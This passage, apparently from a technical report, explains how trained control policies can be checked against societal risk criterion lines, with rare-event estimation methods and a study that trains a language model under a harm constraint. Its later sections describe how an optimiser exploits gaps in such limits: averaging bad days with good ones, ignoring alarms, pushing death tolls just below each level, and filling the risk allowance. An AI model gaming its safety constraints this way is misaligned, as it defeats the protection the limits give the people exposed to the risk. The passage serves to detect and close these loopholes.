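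In a second test, on storing renewable energy, the method found the best policy in all 30 runs when it first gathered at least 5,000 observations, and in 29 of 30 when it gathered 2,000. The best policy cycles through three storage levels. Pooling the costs from all three levels gives a CVaR of 18.41, while calculating a CVaR at each level and averaging the results gives 13.66. A designer who limits CVaR therefore has to pool the outcomes from all levels before calculating it, but can average accident frequencies across levels.

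Wang and colleagues extend their method to a weighted sum of CVaR and average cost. If the average cost is negative reward, a training loop with a CVaR limit has to minimise this same sum for a given multiplier, so a designer could use the method to train under such a limit by adjusting the weight. But their tests took CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of steps, in problems with six states, whereas the Dutch line concerns accidents that happen once in 100,000 years or less often.

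### A language model trained under a dominance constraint

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to give helpful answers under a limit on harm. Two other models, trained on human preferences from the BeaverTails dataset, scored each answer, one for helpfulness and the other for harm. Each answer is a complete episode, so the limit applies to the harm scores of single answers.

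Their method, RAD, adds up the quantile improvements over a reference model (the same language model before this stage of training) and requires a total of at least 10. A multiplier enforces this requirement, much as in the loop above. The baseline, Safe RLHF, requires an average harm score of −10 or lower. The reference model's average was about zero, so both methods require an improvement of about 10.

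Chittepu and colleagues tried seven ways of weighting the quantiles, most of which give more weight to the most harmful answers. The table shows the share of answers that the harm model judged safe. An independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, also compared RAD's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The table shows how often it judged RAD's answer less harmful and how often more harmful, with ties making up the rest.

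| RAD weighting | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| VaR | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Wang distortion | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the reference model. This left little room for improvement, so most of RAD's gains over Safe RLHF are small, and the uniform and VaR versions did slightly worse. The power and exponential weightings have the clearest advantage on HarmBench, although results there varied across the three training runs of each version, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. Both weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

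The weak result for uniform weighting follows from its definition. The sum leaves out any quantile that gets worse, so it is never smaller than the improvement in the average. With uniform weights, RAD's constraint is therefore looser than the one it replaces. Any model that lowers the average by 10 meets it, but so do some models that lower the average by less.

The CVaR version did less harm than Safe RLHF in its worst answers, but its average harm score was higher and it was less helpful. A criterion line would also create this trade-off.

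RAD's limit only requires an improvement on the reference model, so it doesn't enforce an absolute line. If the reference model causes severe harm 1,000 times as often as an authority would tolerate, a large improvement may still leave the new model far over the line. The harm scores also have no natural unit, and a criterion line has to be defined in terms of something countable, such as deaths.

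A designer could replace the reference model with the benchmark plant and limit the total amount by which the policy is worse. A limit of zero would be first-order dominance. A limit above zero would let the policy exceed the line without restricting where. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁵ deaths a year and the benchmark follows the Dutch line. Adding one death to accidents that kill 10 people would reach the limit and exceed the line by about a fifth. Doubling the toll of accidents that kill 100 people would also reach the limit, but would put the policy at four times the line.

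## Checking whether a policy stays below the line

The limits on a criterion line get stricter as accidents get larger, so checking a policy against the line takes the most evidence for the largest accidents. That evidence is also the scarcest, because such accidents almost never happen, even in simulation.

### How long a policy must run without an accident

Suppose accidents with n or more deaths happen independently at a rate of F per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−FT). If F were 3/T, this would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so an assessor who sees no such accident in T years can say with 95 per cent confidence that F is below 3/T. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the car industry standard ISO 21448 contains the same rule. The standard sets the required test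 distance at −ln(α) divided by the accepted rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. For α = 5 per cent, −ln(α) is 3.0.

The table applies this to the Dutch line, 10⁻³/n². The last column gives the time in which a policy exactly on the line would have 100 accidents, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10 per cent.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit | Accident-free years needed | Years needed for 100 accidents |
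|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 100 or more | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000 or more | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion |

If a computer simulates one year of operation per second, three billion years take it 95 years.

The test is also hard to pass. A policy exactly on the line has only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without an accident, and it would have to be nearly 60 times safer to have a 95 per cent chance. An assessor can decide in advance to allow one accident, which raises the bound from 3/T to 4.7/T. But Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after a bad result, because this gives a dangerous system another chance to pass by luck.

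The same shortage affects training. Suppose each round of training simulates a million years, and accidents with 1,000 deaths happen 20 times as often under the policy as the Dutch line allows. Such an accident occurs about once in 50 rounds. In the other rounds its estimated frequency is zero, so the multiplier for that limit falls or stays at zero, as if the policy complied. When an accident does occur, the estimate jumps to 1,000 times the limit, which raises the multiplier by about as much as a thousand rounds without accidents would lower it.

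Even much more common failures take many runs to count. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs. Werling and colleagues find that millions of simulations with a car's full driving software take too long even on a computing cluster, and they recommend methods designed for rare events.

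### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose a valve sticks in one year out of 10,000, and a tenth of those years end in an accident with ten or more deaths. The true frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, so plain simulation needs about 5 million years to produce 50 accidents. The assessor can instead make the valve stick in half of the simulated years. In 1,000 years, it sticks about 500 times and causes about 50 accidents. Sticking is 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each accident counts as 1/5,000 of an accident. The estimate is 50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁵ a year.

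The hard part is knowing which conditions to make more common. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) describe a method that learns this from the simulations and uses the system's current state to select disturbances (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). They tested it on four control systems with 50,000 runs per trial. The table shows the average error over ten trials. The last column is calculated from the standard formula for sampling error.

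| System | Failures per run | Error, plain simulation | Error, importance sampling | Plain runs needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 6% | 9 million |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 9% | 1.3 million |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 18% | 0.9 million |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 9% | 1.2 million |

The method therefore saved between about 95 and 99 per cent of the runs. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but a rival importance-sampling method sampled only one of these failures, and its estimate was 54 per cent too low. Its ten trials agreed closely, so repeating the test did not reveal the error.

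Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used importance sampling to estimate how often three language models fail at simple arithmetic problems with varying names and numbers. The reduction in runs compared with plain sampling depended on how concentrated the failures were. In one problem, a single number accounted for 81 per cent of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and importance sampling cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. In most other cases the factor was between 1 and 17, with standard errors mostly around 1 per cent. Importance sampling would likewise help far more at a plant where nearly all large accidents start with one valve than at a plant where they come from many unrelated combinations of faults.

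Kim and colleagues also drew a fixed share of their samples from the original conditions. With a share of 10 per cent, no failure can count for more than ten times its normal weight, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate as easily. But the samples may still never include a kind of failure that the method has missed.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare accident through a series of more common steps. The simulator saves its complete state whenever an accident reaches the first level. The assessor restarts it many times from these saved states, with new random events each time, and records what share of the runs reach the next level. Multiplying the shares gives the frequency:

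F(40) = F(10) × (share of these accidents that reach 20) × (share of those that reach 40)

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses a version of splitting with thresholds fixed in advance. If these are set to the levels of the criterion line, one series of simulations estimates the frequency at every limit. The spacing of the levels also works well for splitting. If a policy's accident frequencies lie on a line with a slope of minus two and each level is double the last, a quarter of the accidents that reach one level also reach the next. Users of splitting often aim for a tenth, which at this slope requires each level to be 3.16 times the last.

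Levels defined by the number of deaths don't help before anyone has died, and the Dutch line allows a ten-death accident at most once in 100,000 years. The designer has to add earlier levels, such as a pressure alarm, a leak and a gas cloud that crosses the fence. If a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next, five steps lead to ten deaths and four more lead to 1,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that implies about 20,000 runs per step, or 180,000 for all nine. Plain simulation would need 100 billion runs.

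Splitting can perform much worse in practice than in theory. If an explosion kills everyone at once, the death toll jumps past all the levels, leaving no intermediate state to restart from. The levels then have to describe conditions before the explosion, such as how much gas has leaked and how many people are nearby. In the cruise control test by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, splitting eliminated nearly all the simulations otherwise needed but overestimated the risk of severe injuries.

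Badly placed levels are one source of error. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested a program that recognises handwritten digits and misread 0.40 per cent of slightly altered images. Conventional splitting estimated the rate at 0.96 per cent. Their own method, which learns how close each image is to causing a failure and sets the levels accordingly, estimated it at 0.40 per cent but needed about 50 per cent more runs. It also comes with a statistical guarantee that, with 95 per cent confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An assessor, however, needs a limit on how far the method can underestimate the danger, which this guarantee does not provide.

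*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that replaces the hard levels with gradual ones. The paper compares two learned racing policies with almost equal average scores, 903 and 899. One scored very low in about 25 of every million runs, the other in about 10. With the same number of simulations for each method, at most 100,000, neural bridge sampling had typical errors of 48 and 35 per cent, while plain simulation and ordinary splitting both had errors of around 100 per cent.

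Ordinary splitting had an error of 18 per cent on a rocket landing, against 105 per cent for plain simulation. On a small car that has to climb a hill, it did worse than plain simulation because the failures formed a thin, irregular region that the method explored poorly. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses the same kind of learned transformation as neural bridge sampling to cover separate failure regions better. According to the industry review *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test automated cars already use techniques like splitting, but find them limited when scenarios have many variables.

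### Extrapolating from smaller accidents

Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the largest events in the data and extend it to larger ones. Suppose 10 million simulated years contain 100 accidents with ten or more deaths, and their sizes follow a power law with an exponent α of about 2. The standard error of α is α/√100, or 0.2, so its 95 per cent range is roughly 1.6 to 2.4. If the curve is extended to 100 deaths, the estimated frequency could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. At 1,000 deaths, the factor is about six. A policy would therefore pass if its estimated frequency at 1,000 deaths were less than a sixth of the limit, and this test would use 1/300 of the simulated years that the accident-free test requires.

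This calculation assumes that the power law continues, which is doubtful if large accidents have different causes from small ones. For example, data on vehicles striking workers can't be used to estimate how far a toxic cloud can travel. The result also depends on the choice of curve. A normal distribution fitted to the Dutch line at 10 and 100 deaths gives a frequency below 10⁻⁴⁷ at 1,000 deaths, where the line allows 10⁻⁹.

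Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems with a method that assumes a normal distribution but tests the fit and transforms the data if necessary. An authority would first set the tolerated failure probability, and the method would then calculate an upper bound for the system. On small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact answers. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption does not hold for every kind of system.

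Engineers estimate car crash rates by extrapolating from near misses. They might measure the seconds left before a collision in each near miss, fit a curve to the shortest times and extend it to zero. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues obtained crash rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than an accident-free test would need. The result depended heavily on how they measured a near miss. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar study by Anis and colleagues, who used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Both studies estimate how often cars crash, so a designer would still have to work out how many people each crash kills.

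In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value methods to forecast, from a small set of test questions, how often a language model will misbehave when it answers far more questions in public use. Their forecasts have no uncertainty estimates. They list adding these and testing how well each curve fits as possible improvements, and an assessor would need both before using such a forecast for the top of a criterion line.

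### Accidents missing from the simulator

All these methods reduce the sampling error that comes from simulating too few accidents, but more runs don't reduce model error, which comes from differences between the simulator and the real plant. If the simulator contains no way for an accident to kill 1,000 people, F(1000) is zero in every run. After three billion simulated years, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ a year with 95 per cent confidence. That bound is correct for the simulator, but it is not evidence about whether a real accident could be that large.

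Even a small doubt about the simulator can matter more than all the simulated evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the simulator omits a kind of accident that would kill 1,000 people once every 10,000 years. That possibility adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ a year to the expected frequency, a hundred times what the Dutch line allows.

For example, Sinha and colleagues tested a hill-climbing car with a controller that other researchers had proved would reach a required score from every starting position in a given range, as long as the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random speed at the start, which the proof didn't cover, it missed that score in 16 of every million runs.

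Comparing the simulator with real accident records helps at the lower levels, where records exist. At the highest levels, the assessor has to rely on engineers' lists of what could go wrong and on past disasters at similar plants. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, and concluded that none can fully replace it.

### Errors in the death toll

The simulator usually calculates an accident's death toll as the number of people exposed times the probability that an exposed person dies. An error in either factor shifts the F-N curve horizontally. If every true death toll is s times its estimate, the curve moves to the right by a factor of s, and a policy that seemed to lie exactly on a line with slope minus α exceeds the line's frequency limit by a factor of s^α.

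Suppose a gas cloud reaches 400 people and the model assumes that 10 per cent of them die. The Dutch line allows an accident with 40 deaths 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. If 25 per cent die instead, the toll is 100 and the limit falls to 10⁻⁷ a year. Underestimating the death rate by a factor of 2.5 therefore makes the permitted frequency 6.3 times too high. Under a line with a slope of minus one, it would be 2.5 times too high.

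Under a steep line, variation in the death toll matters too, as Jonkman showed. Suppose half of all accidents kill twice as many people as the model predicts and the other half kill half as many. If the predicted curve follows a line with slope minus two, the true frequencies are (4 + ¼)/2, or about 2.1, times the predicted ones. A simulator that always uses the average number of people on a street underestimates the frequencies in the same way, because the street may be empty at night and full during a festival.

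The policy can influence both factors, and the type of collision matters too. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) assigns severity to different types of collision based on their energy, and allows engineers to substitute a more accurate severity model. An assessor can use the same kind of substitution to check a policy. If the simulator stores where the gas went and who was there, the assessor can recalculate the death tolls under several assumptions and see whether the policy stays below the line in every case.

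### What an assessor should ask to see

The evidence should come from new simulations of the final policy, because training tends to select policies that were lucky in earlier simulations. Suppose a designer has 20 policies that all lie exactly on the limit. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test that allows no accidents, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

The assessor should then ask for the F-N curve with a confidence band and check that its upper edge stays below the line at every level. For each level, the designer should state how many simulated accidents support the estimate and whether any of it is extrapolated. Bands from importance sampling need particular care. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that confidence in such estimates is hard to quantify when simulations are few, and proposes an estimator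 whose guarantee holds for a limited number of runs.

If a band has 95 per cent confidence at each of seven levels, the chances of error can add up to 35 per cent, leaving only 65 per cent confidence in the whole curve. To keep 95 per cent overall, the designer has to divide the 5 per cent chance of error among the levels. Equal shares raise the accident-free time needed for a limit of 10⁻⁹ from 3.0 to 4.9 billion years. Giving the top level 4 per cent and dividing the remaining 1 per cent among the other six takes only 3.2 billion years for the metro's seven limits, because the lower limits are less strict and the same simulations can check them with higher confidence. The chances of error also add up when an estimate multiplies separately measured factors, such as the frequency of leaks and the share of leaks that kill. Two factors at 97.5 per cent confidence each give 95 per cent for the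 product.

Finally, the assessor should see the scenarios behind the top level, including what failed first, what the policy did next, how many people were nearby and how much each scenario contributes to the estimate. If one simulated accident accounts for half of the estimated frequency, the estimate is fragile. If all the scenarios begin with the same stuck valve, the assessor should ask whether other causes are rarer or were left out of the search. If no scenario reached the top level, the designer should show the simulated accidents that came closest and explain what stopped them from getting worse.

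## How the limits fail or get exploited

A policy can pass every check against a criterion line and still be one that an authority would refuse, either because the line itself is flawed or because training exploited a gap in how the designer encoded it. In the best-known criticism of criterion lines, *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

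### Two systems that just pass

The counterexample compares two systems against the line C(n) = 1/n. One kills ten people 0.1 times a year, and the other kills a hundred people 0.01 times a year. Both touch the line, so the largest value of F(n)/C(n) is 1 for each.

Judged as a single operation, the two systems have a combined allowance of 2/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. The line allows 0.2 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, and the pair has 0.11. It allows 0.02 with a hundred or more, and the pair has 0.01. The largest ratio of actual to allowed frequency is 0.55, so the pair is comfortably tolerable. Evans and Høj explain that consistency would require two systems that are each just tolerable to be just tolerable together.

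The reverse case is more troubling. If both accident frequencies rise by 80 per cent, each system alone has a ratio of 1.8 and fails, but the pair together has a ratio of 0.99 and passes. An operator whose two plants had both been refused could get them approved by submitting them as a single system.

Decision theorists call a rule *incoherent* if its result depends on how the problem is presented. The F-N test is incoherent in this sense because it uses only the worst ratio, and the two systems have their worst ratios at different accident sizes. Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise *expected disutility*, the average harm from accidents on some chosen scale. These averages add across systems. If the scale is deaths, each system causes an average of one death a year, and the pair causes two against a combined budget of two. The same holds for squared deaths or any other scale.

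Expected disutility removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the disutility function. In *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, Bedford (2013) criticises the family of functions that analysts had used since the 1970s, in which one parameter was supposed to control risk aversion. Bedford shows that these functions are averse to disasters but neutral towards risk, and that they are insensitive to uncertainty about accident frequencies. For example, a plant whose accident frequency is known to be 10⁻⁵ scores the same as one whose frequency is equally likely to be zero or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Bedford proposes a family with two parameters, one for each kind of aversion.

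A defender of the line can also reply that 0.55 is correct. If society accepts 0.2 accidents a year with ten or more deaths from these two systems and they cause 0.11, they could cause more and stay within the limit. On this reading, the line is a list of separate allowances, and the ratio is not meant to measure how bad a system is. The reply works for a list of limits in a training problem, but it lets the operator choose the grouping that gives the best verdict.

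### Mixing policies

The inconsistency runs in only one direction. If F₁(n) and F₂(n) are both at most C(n), then so is any weighted average of them:

w·F₁(n) + (1 − w)·F₂(n) ≤ C(n)

If a plant follows one policy for a share w of the year and another for the rest, and switching causes no accidents of its own, its F-N curve is exactly the time-weighted average of the two policies' curves. *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) gives the standard result for probabilities, that the distribution function of a mixture is the weighted sum of those of its parts. Mixing tolerable policies in this way therefore always gives a tolerable policy.

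An F-N curve usually leaves some of the line's allowance unused, and an optimiser will use it. Suppose that Evans and Verlander's two systems are two processes at one plant, which has to meet the line 1/n as a whole. Either process alone can run at its full permitted rate and cause one expected death a year. The plant can also run the second process at its full rate and the first at nine-tenths of its full rate. F(10) is then 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1 and F(100) is 0.01, both exactly on the line, but output and expected deaths are 1.9 times as high. With enough processes of different accident sizes, expected deaths could approach the 7.5 times that Høj calculates for a curve touching the line everywhere up to 1,000 deaths. A designer who wants to prevent this needs a limit on expected deaths as well as the line.

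Chance constraints also still hold after mixing, because they limit probabilities. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proves similarly that a mixture of two distributions with the same VaR also has that VaR. CVaR limits may not hold after mixing, as the earlier example of an operator tossing a coin each January showed. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019), which uses another name for CVaR, proves in general that the CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its parts' CVaRs. The two are equal when the parts have the same VaR.

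### Bad days averaged with good ones

An optimiser can also mix a tolerable policy with an intolerable one. The three-mode plant, for example, ran in mode B for 18 days a year, and on those days the rate of hundred-death accidents was 20 times the permitted rate.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) calls an extreme version of this *stochastic self-destruction*. In its example, a rover must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A is worth more, but there is an even chance that it is rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The expected-cost budget is 5. A sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time then reports whether tunnel A has rocks. The expected cost of entering is 8 if it reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The optimal policy enters tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although tunnel B is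 free of them, because the two reports are equally likely and the average expected cost of 5 is within the budget.

A plant could behave in the same way. Suppose a pressure alarm sounds on one day in a hundred, and an accident is 50 times as likely on those days. If the accident rate on ordinary days is two-thirds of the limit, the neighbours face 33 times the limit on alarm days. The policy can ignore every alarm and still comply, because the average is 0.99 × 0.67 + 0.01 × 33 ≈ 1 times the limit. An assessor can detect this by calculating a separate accident rate for each warning the policy could have seen.

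Ho and colleagues fix this by applying the budget again after every possible history. The expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the budget, so the rover has to take tunnel B when the sensor reports rocks. On benchmark problems, their policies earned rewards competitive with those of ordinary constrained policies. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit only the expected future cost, with a threshold that depends on the current state.

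Letting the threshold depend on the state is useful for handling accidents. Once a toxic cloud has killed nine people, the chance of a tenth death may be one in two, and no policy can bring it down to 10⁻⁵. A designer can set a looser threshold for such emergencies and a strict one for every state before them.

Gan and Mandal show that, under limits of this kind, a policy based only on the current state can do worse than one that also uses the history. Finding even a nearly optimal policy of the simpler kind is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Their algorithm instead finds a policy that uses the history, and does so in polynomial time by carrying forward two targets, one for future reward and one for future cost. That policy may exceed each threshold by a small chosen amount, which would have to be far below 10⁻⁷ on the Dutch line. Their model also has only one cost, whereas a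 criterion line needs one for each level.

### After the threshold has been crossed

Once a year's deaths have passed the threshold of a chance constraint, later accidents that year add no penalty. The optimiser will then choose whatever earns most, which at the three-mode plant is mode B for the rest of the year.

Investors face a similar incentive. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro analyse investors who maximise expected utility under a limit on VaR. These investors often choose more exposure to risky assets than investors with no limit, and they lose more when losses occur. Basak and Shapiro suggest a limit based on expected loss instead, which still counts each further loss beyond the threshold.

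Frequency limits avoid this problem, but the policy may still act badly after a disaster because its training included so few of them. The F-N curve won't reveal this. If a disaster happens once in ten million years and the plant is then a thousand times more dangerous for the rest of the year, the curve rises by less than 0.01%. An assessor can test for the problem by starting simulations on the day after a large accident and comparing their accident rate with that of simulations started on an ordinary day.

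### Deaths just below the next level

A policy optimised under these limits has an incentive to exploit the gaps between levels. Suppose the levels are 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths and the policy chooses how large a batch of chemicals to process. The limits don't distinguish a batch that would kill 10 people if it exploded from one that would kill 99, so they give the policy no reason for choosing the smaller batch.

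If every accident moved up in this way, the plant would have accidents with 99, 999 and 1,000 deaths, and would meet all three Dutch limits exactly. It would average 0.00108 deaths a year. A plant that followed the line itself from 10 to 1,000 deaths would average 0.00019, so the gaps between the limits allow 5.6 times as many deaths.

The symptom is a cluster of simulated accidents just below each level. Since the simulator records each accident's full death toll, the designer can check the curve at every size after training, not only at the training levels. Where the curve exceeds the line, the designer adds a level and trains again. This process has to end because there are finitely many whole numbers below the largest possible death toll. Cautious limits prevent the excess from the start, and a penalty for each death weakens the incentive to let tolls rise to just below a level.

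### Filling the allowance

British operators of ordinary sites must keep reducing risks below the criterion line as far as is reasonably practicable. Spouge and Skjong note that most ships satisfy the other risk criteria, so decisions about safety measures for ships usually depend on costs and benefits.

An optimiser has no such duty unless the designer writes it in, and the added risk accumulates across a country. If a thousand Dutch sites each ran at a tenth of their criterion line, an accident with ten or more deaths would happen somewhere in the country about once in a thousand years. If learned policies moved every site up to the line, such an accident would happen about once in a hundred years, even though every site would still meet the criterion.

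When a policy fills its risk allowance, the ratio F(n)/C(n) is close to 1 at several levels and the multipliers are above zero. These signs alone don't prove that the policy takes too much risk, because the criterion line doesn't account for the value of what the policy earns by taking it. At the three-mode plant, mode A causes 0.0002 deaths a year, which comes to £3,300 at £16.5 million per death, the highest price that HSE's withdrawn guidance supports. If a unit of reward is worth £1,000, mode A earns £10,000 a year and the policy should go on filling its allowance. If a unit is worth £200, mode A earns £2,000, and a policy trained with this price per death would run the plant slowly all year.

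Using the full allowance also leaves no margin for estimation error. If a policy is trained until its estimated frequency equals the limit, its true frequency has roughly an even chance of being higher. If the estimate has a standard error of 30 per cent, the designer would have to set the training limit at about half the criterion line to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

### One operation, many lines

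If every unit of an operation gets its own line, the total allowance grows with the number of units. For example, if an owner divides one site into ten on paper and each gets the full British criterion, the limit for the same installations rises from one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years to one every 500 years.

Spouge and Skjong warn that applying the same F-N line to every ship is too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones. Operators might then replace a large ship with several smaller ones, which could increase the total risk.

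A car can also exceed the criterion line if each hazard is checked against it separately. If 50 hazards each reach a tenth of the allowed frequency, their total is five times the limit. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that carmakers tend to analyse hazards one at a time and to call a car safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The industry's functional safety standard doesn't explicitly require them to add the risks together, though UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends it.

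One remedy is to make the allowance proportional to the size of the operation. Spouge and Skjong report that one oil and gas company scales its F-N criteria by the value of the installation, so an installation worth half as much gets half the allowance. The other remedy is to set a single line for the whole operation and divide it among the units, with the shares adding up to no more than the total. The optimiser can choose the shares if all the units train against the same limits. Each unit then faces the same penalty for an accident of a given size, as Evans and Verlander's rule of minimising expected disutility would also require.

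A pooled limit can also be met when all the risk is concentrated in one place. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (2012) compares two ways of assessing a pipeline through a town. The British standards body BSI adds up the risk along the whole stretch and averages it to one kilometre, while the Dutch research organisation TNO assesses the worst kilometre. In the journal's example of a six-kilometre stretch, some individual kilometres lie above the criterion line, and averaging could hide them. A designer therefore needs a line for the whole operation and a local limit for each place.

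### One driver in a thousand cars

Copies of one policy can fail together. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that putting the same computer driver in every vehicle lets a whole fleet learn from each mistake but also gives it common causes of failure. A defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once. Groups of robotaxis have already become stranded, in one case reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network.

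Koopman and Widen put the American road death rate at about one per 74 million miles. At that rate, a car driven 7,400 miles a year would cause one death every 10,000 years on average, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would cause one every ten years.

Two fleets with this same rate can differ in how many people die at once. In one, every fatal crash has its own cause and kills one person. In the other, all fatal crashes come from faulty updates, which arrive once in a thousand years on average and reach every car. Each car then has a 10 per cent chance of a crash that kills one person before engineers withdraw the update, so about a hundred people die. Both fleets average 0.1 deaths a year, and records kept car by car would show the same rate for both.

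The table counts all deaths from one cause as one accident. It includes a third fleet in which a tenth of the risk comes from faulty updates, and a line that the independent fleet just meets.

| Deaths from one cause | Independent faults | Shared faults | One-tenth shared | Line 0.1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
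| 100 or more | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

When faults are shared across the fleet, fatal accidents are a hundred times rarer but kill far more people. That fleet exceeds the line by a factor of 25 at 50 deaths and by a factor of about 70 at its worst point, near 90 deaths. A fleet with only a tenth of its risk shared still exceeds the line by a factor of about seven. All three fleets would pass under a line of 0.1/n, because any fleet averaging 0.1 deaths a year stays within that line regardless of how much of the risk is shared.

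Releasing each update to 50 cars first would greatly reduce the chance that a faulty one reaches the whole fleet. The chance that none of the 50 has a fatal crash is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If engineers wait long enough and stop the release at the first death, a faulty update reaches the other 950 cars only once in about 190,000 years, and the whole curve falls below 0.1/n². A milder fault is more likely to get past the first 50 cars, though it then kills fewer people. With a 4 per cent chance of a fatal crash per car, the fleet would exceed the line by about a sixth.

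Running different policies in different cars also helps. If ten policies each run in a hundred cars, and each gets faulty updates at the same rate as a single policy would, faults are ten times as common but kill about ten people each. The worst excess falls from 70 times the line to about 5.5 times. This works only if the policies don't share faults, which is doubtful if they learned from the same data.

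Neither measure does much against a power cut, which reaches every car at once and may confuse every policy. The designer has to list such triggers and include them in the simulation. If trigger j happens g_j times a year, the fleet's curve is

F(n) = Σ g_j × (probability that trigger j kills n or more people across the fleet)

plus the accidents that have no shared cause. If the cars crash independently once the trigger has occurred, the designer can estimate each probability from simulations of a single car. But the result is no longer an average of what happens to each car, so a limit on each car's crash rate can't enforce it. Training has to treat the fleet as one system, with a label for each shared cause. In a simulator with only one car, a fault can never cause a second crash in another car, so the fleet's largest accidents never appear.
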